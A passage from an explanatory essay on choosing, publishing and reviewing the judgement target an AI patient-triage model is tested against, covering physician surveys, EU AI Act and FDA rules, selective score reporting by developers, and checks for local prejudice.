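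By October 2026 the project had apparently not published a paper on its international survey, but Kohane described some findings in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans* (2026). The project had put difficult cases to doctors around the world. In one, which resembled the earlier case of the woman with anorexia, doctors split evenly over the feeding tube. American doctors gave much more weight to autonomy than doctors in East Asia, South America or Central Europe. On average, the AI models agreed more often with doctors elsewhere than with American ones.

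This fits the results for the four models that fell outside the range of Chandak's US panel, all of which gave autonomy much less weight than the panel did. But the interview doesn't cover how many doctors the project included, how it recruited them or how large the regional differences were. The anorexia case may also mix medical and ethical disagreement. In Kohane's description, the doctor hears no bowel sounds, which could make some doctors hesitate to feed the patient through the gut whatever they think about autonomy.

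The dilemmas that Chandak, Kohane and their colleagues published are more useful to a clinic today, because the cases, the physicians' anonymous answers and the code are open. But only US physicians answered them, while the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study is meant to include lay people.

### What regulators require

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Their developers will have to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, document how they labelled their data, and make human oversight possible. These duties do not specify whose judgement the labels should follow.

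The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. An ordinary appointment queue probably falls outside the entry for emergency triage, but the software could still be high-risk for another reason, such as counting as a medical device.

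The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that companies explain how they established their reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the standard, companies should describe how they combined the clinicians' judgements and how much these varied, both between clinicians and when the same clinician judged again. The recommendations don't bind companies.

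The FDA treats a reference standard as the best available representation of the truth about a patient's condition. That suits software that looks for bleeding on a brain scan, but it fits the clinic's queue poorly, because the seven panel members disagree about how to weigh urgency against years of life gained, not about a fact they are all trying to measure. The clinic can still follow the FDA's advice on reporting, which would show outsiders how divided the panel was.

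Neither the FDA nor any other federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI, the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). Recommendations issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI leave most of the work to individual facilities. Cohen notes that only some hospitals can afford it. A small clinic may therefore end up with the vendor's target because it has no money to set its own.

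### Could a developer report only the flattering target?

If the clinic keeps several targets, the developer of model B can advertise 79% agreement and never mention the 73%. Luck makes the temptation stronger. Suppose a model would match each of five targets on 75% of pairs in the long run. On 48 pairs, the standard error is:

SE = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 48) ≈ 0.06

If the five scores varied independently, the highest would average about 1.16 standard errors above 75%, or 82%. Real targets share many answers, so luck would usually raise the highest score by less.

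Drug trials face the same problem, and researchers deal with it by naming the main outcome before the trial starts. The clinic's published record likewise names the board's target for the queue before the test. The headline score is measured against that target, and the clinic reports the scores for rival targets beside it, whatever the results. The clinic should run the test itself, because a developer with access to the sealed answers could try many versions of a model and submit the one that happened to score highest.

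A developer limited to a single target could still choose a flattering one. The program that predicted patients' costs looked sound until researchers compared it with a different target. The risk of a flattering choice is a good reason to control who chooses the headline target, but not to stop using other targets.

### Would local targets entrench local prejudice?

At a 2025 conference, someone asked Kohane whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code. Harvard Magazine reports that he said yes, and that developers can and should adjust models to reflect local differences. This is risky because a community's doctors may agree because they share a prejudice. In the same talk, Kohane described how battlefield triage in the Napoleonic era came to put survival ahead of military rank. A few years before that change, a panel of officers might have voted unanimously to put rank first, and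 the clinic's procedure would have recorded that as agreement.

Fixed requirements offer some protection because no local vote can override them. The clinic can copy each of its 150 pairs, change only a patient's ethnicity, language or insurance, and reject any model whose answers shift. It can run the same check on its panel by giving members different versions. Answers from another region would also show where the local panel is unusual and should explain its answers.

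These checks work best for prejudices that somebody has thought to name. A panel that gives the lowest priority to patients who have missed appointments may not realise that it is penalising those who can't get time off work. Not every regional difference is a prejudice, either. Kohane suggests that American doctors may stress autonomy because of their training or because they fear malpractice suits. If fear is the main reason, a target copied from these doctors would partly serve to protect them, and patients would have reason to object.

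A single worldwide target would still reflect some particular place's values, and fewer people would be able to notice. The better argument for local targets is that a patient can find the board that approved the target and demand its reasons. That argument fails if the people who lose out have no voice on the panel and nowhere to complain.

### Would publishing a target freeze it?

Once a clinic has paid for a panel, tested a model and trained its staff, it has strong reasons not to change the target. The AI could also make the target look more settled than it is, because doctors who see a queue ordered by urgency every morning may come to think of that order as natural. A retest would then show that they agree with the target, but their agreement would come from using the system.

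An unpublished target can last even longer, because nobody knows what to challenge. Percival's rule let any doctor in doubt ask for a further consultation, and the clinic can extend that right to its patients. The review date also helps, provided the target expires unless the board renews it. Otherwise, a busy board could postpone the review every year.

To keep the AI from influencing its own review, the clinic should collect the new judgements before panel members see the model's order, and include some people from a clinic that doesn't use the model. It should also ask for reasons, since people's answers to close cases change between sessions even when their values haven't. Suppose four members now put the 58-year-old first. If their reason is that the diabetes nurse can now see urgent patients the same day, the facts have changed and the board can update the target quickly. If they now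 think years to gain should count for more, the board has to reopen its choice between the two principles, and the 72-year-old should have a say before it decides.
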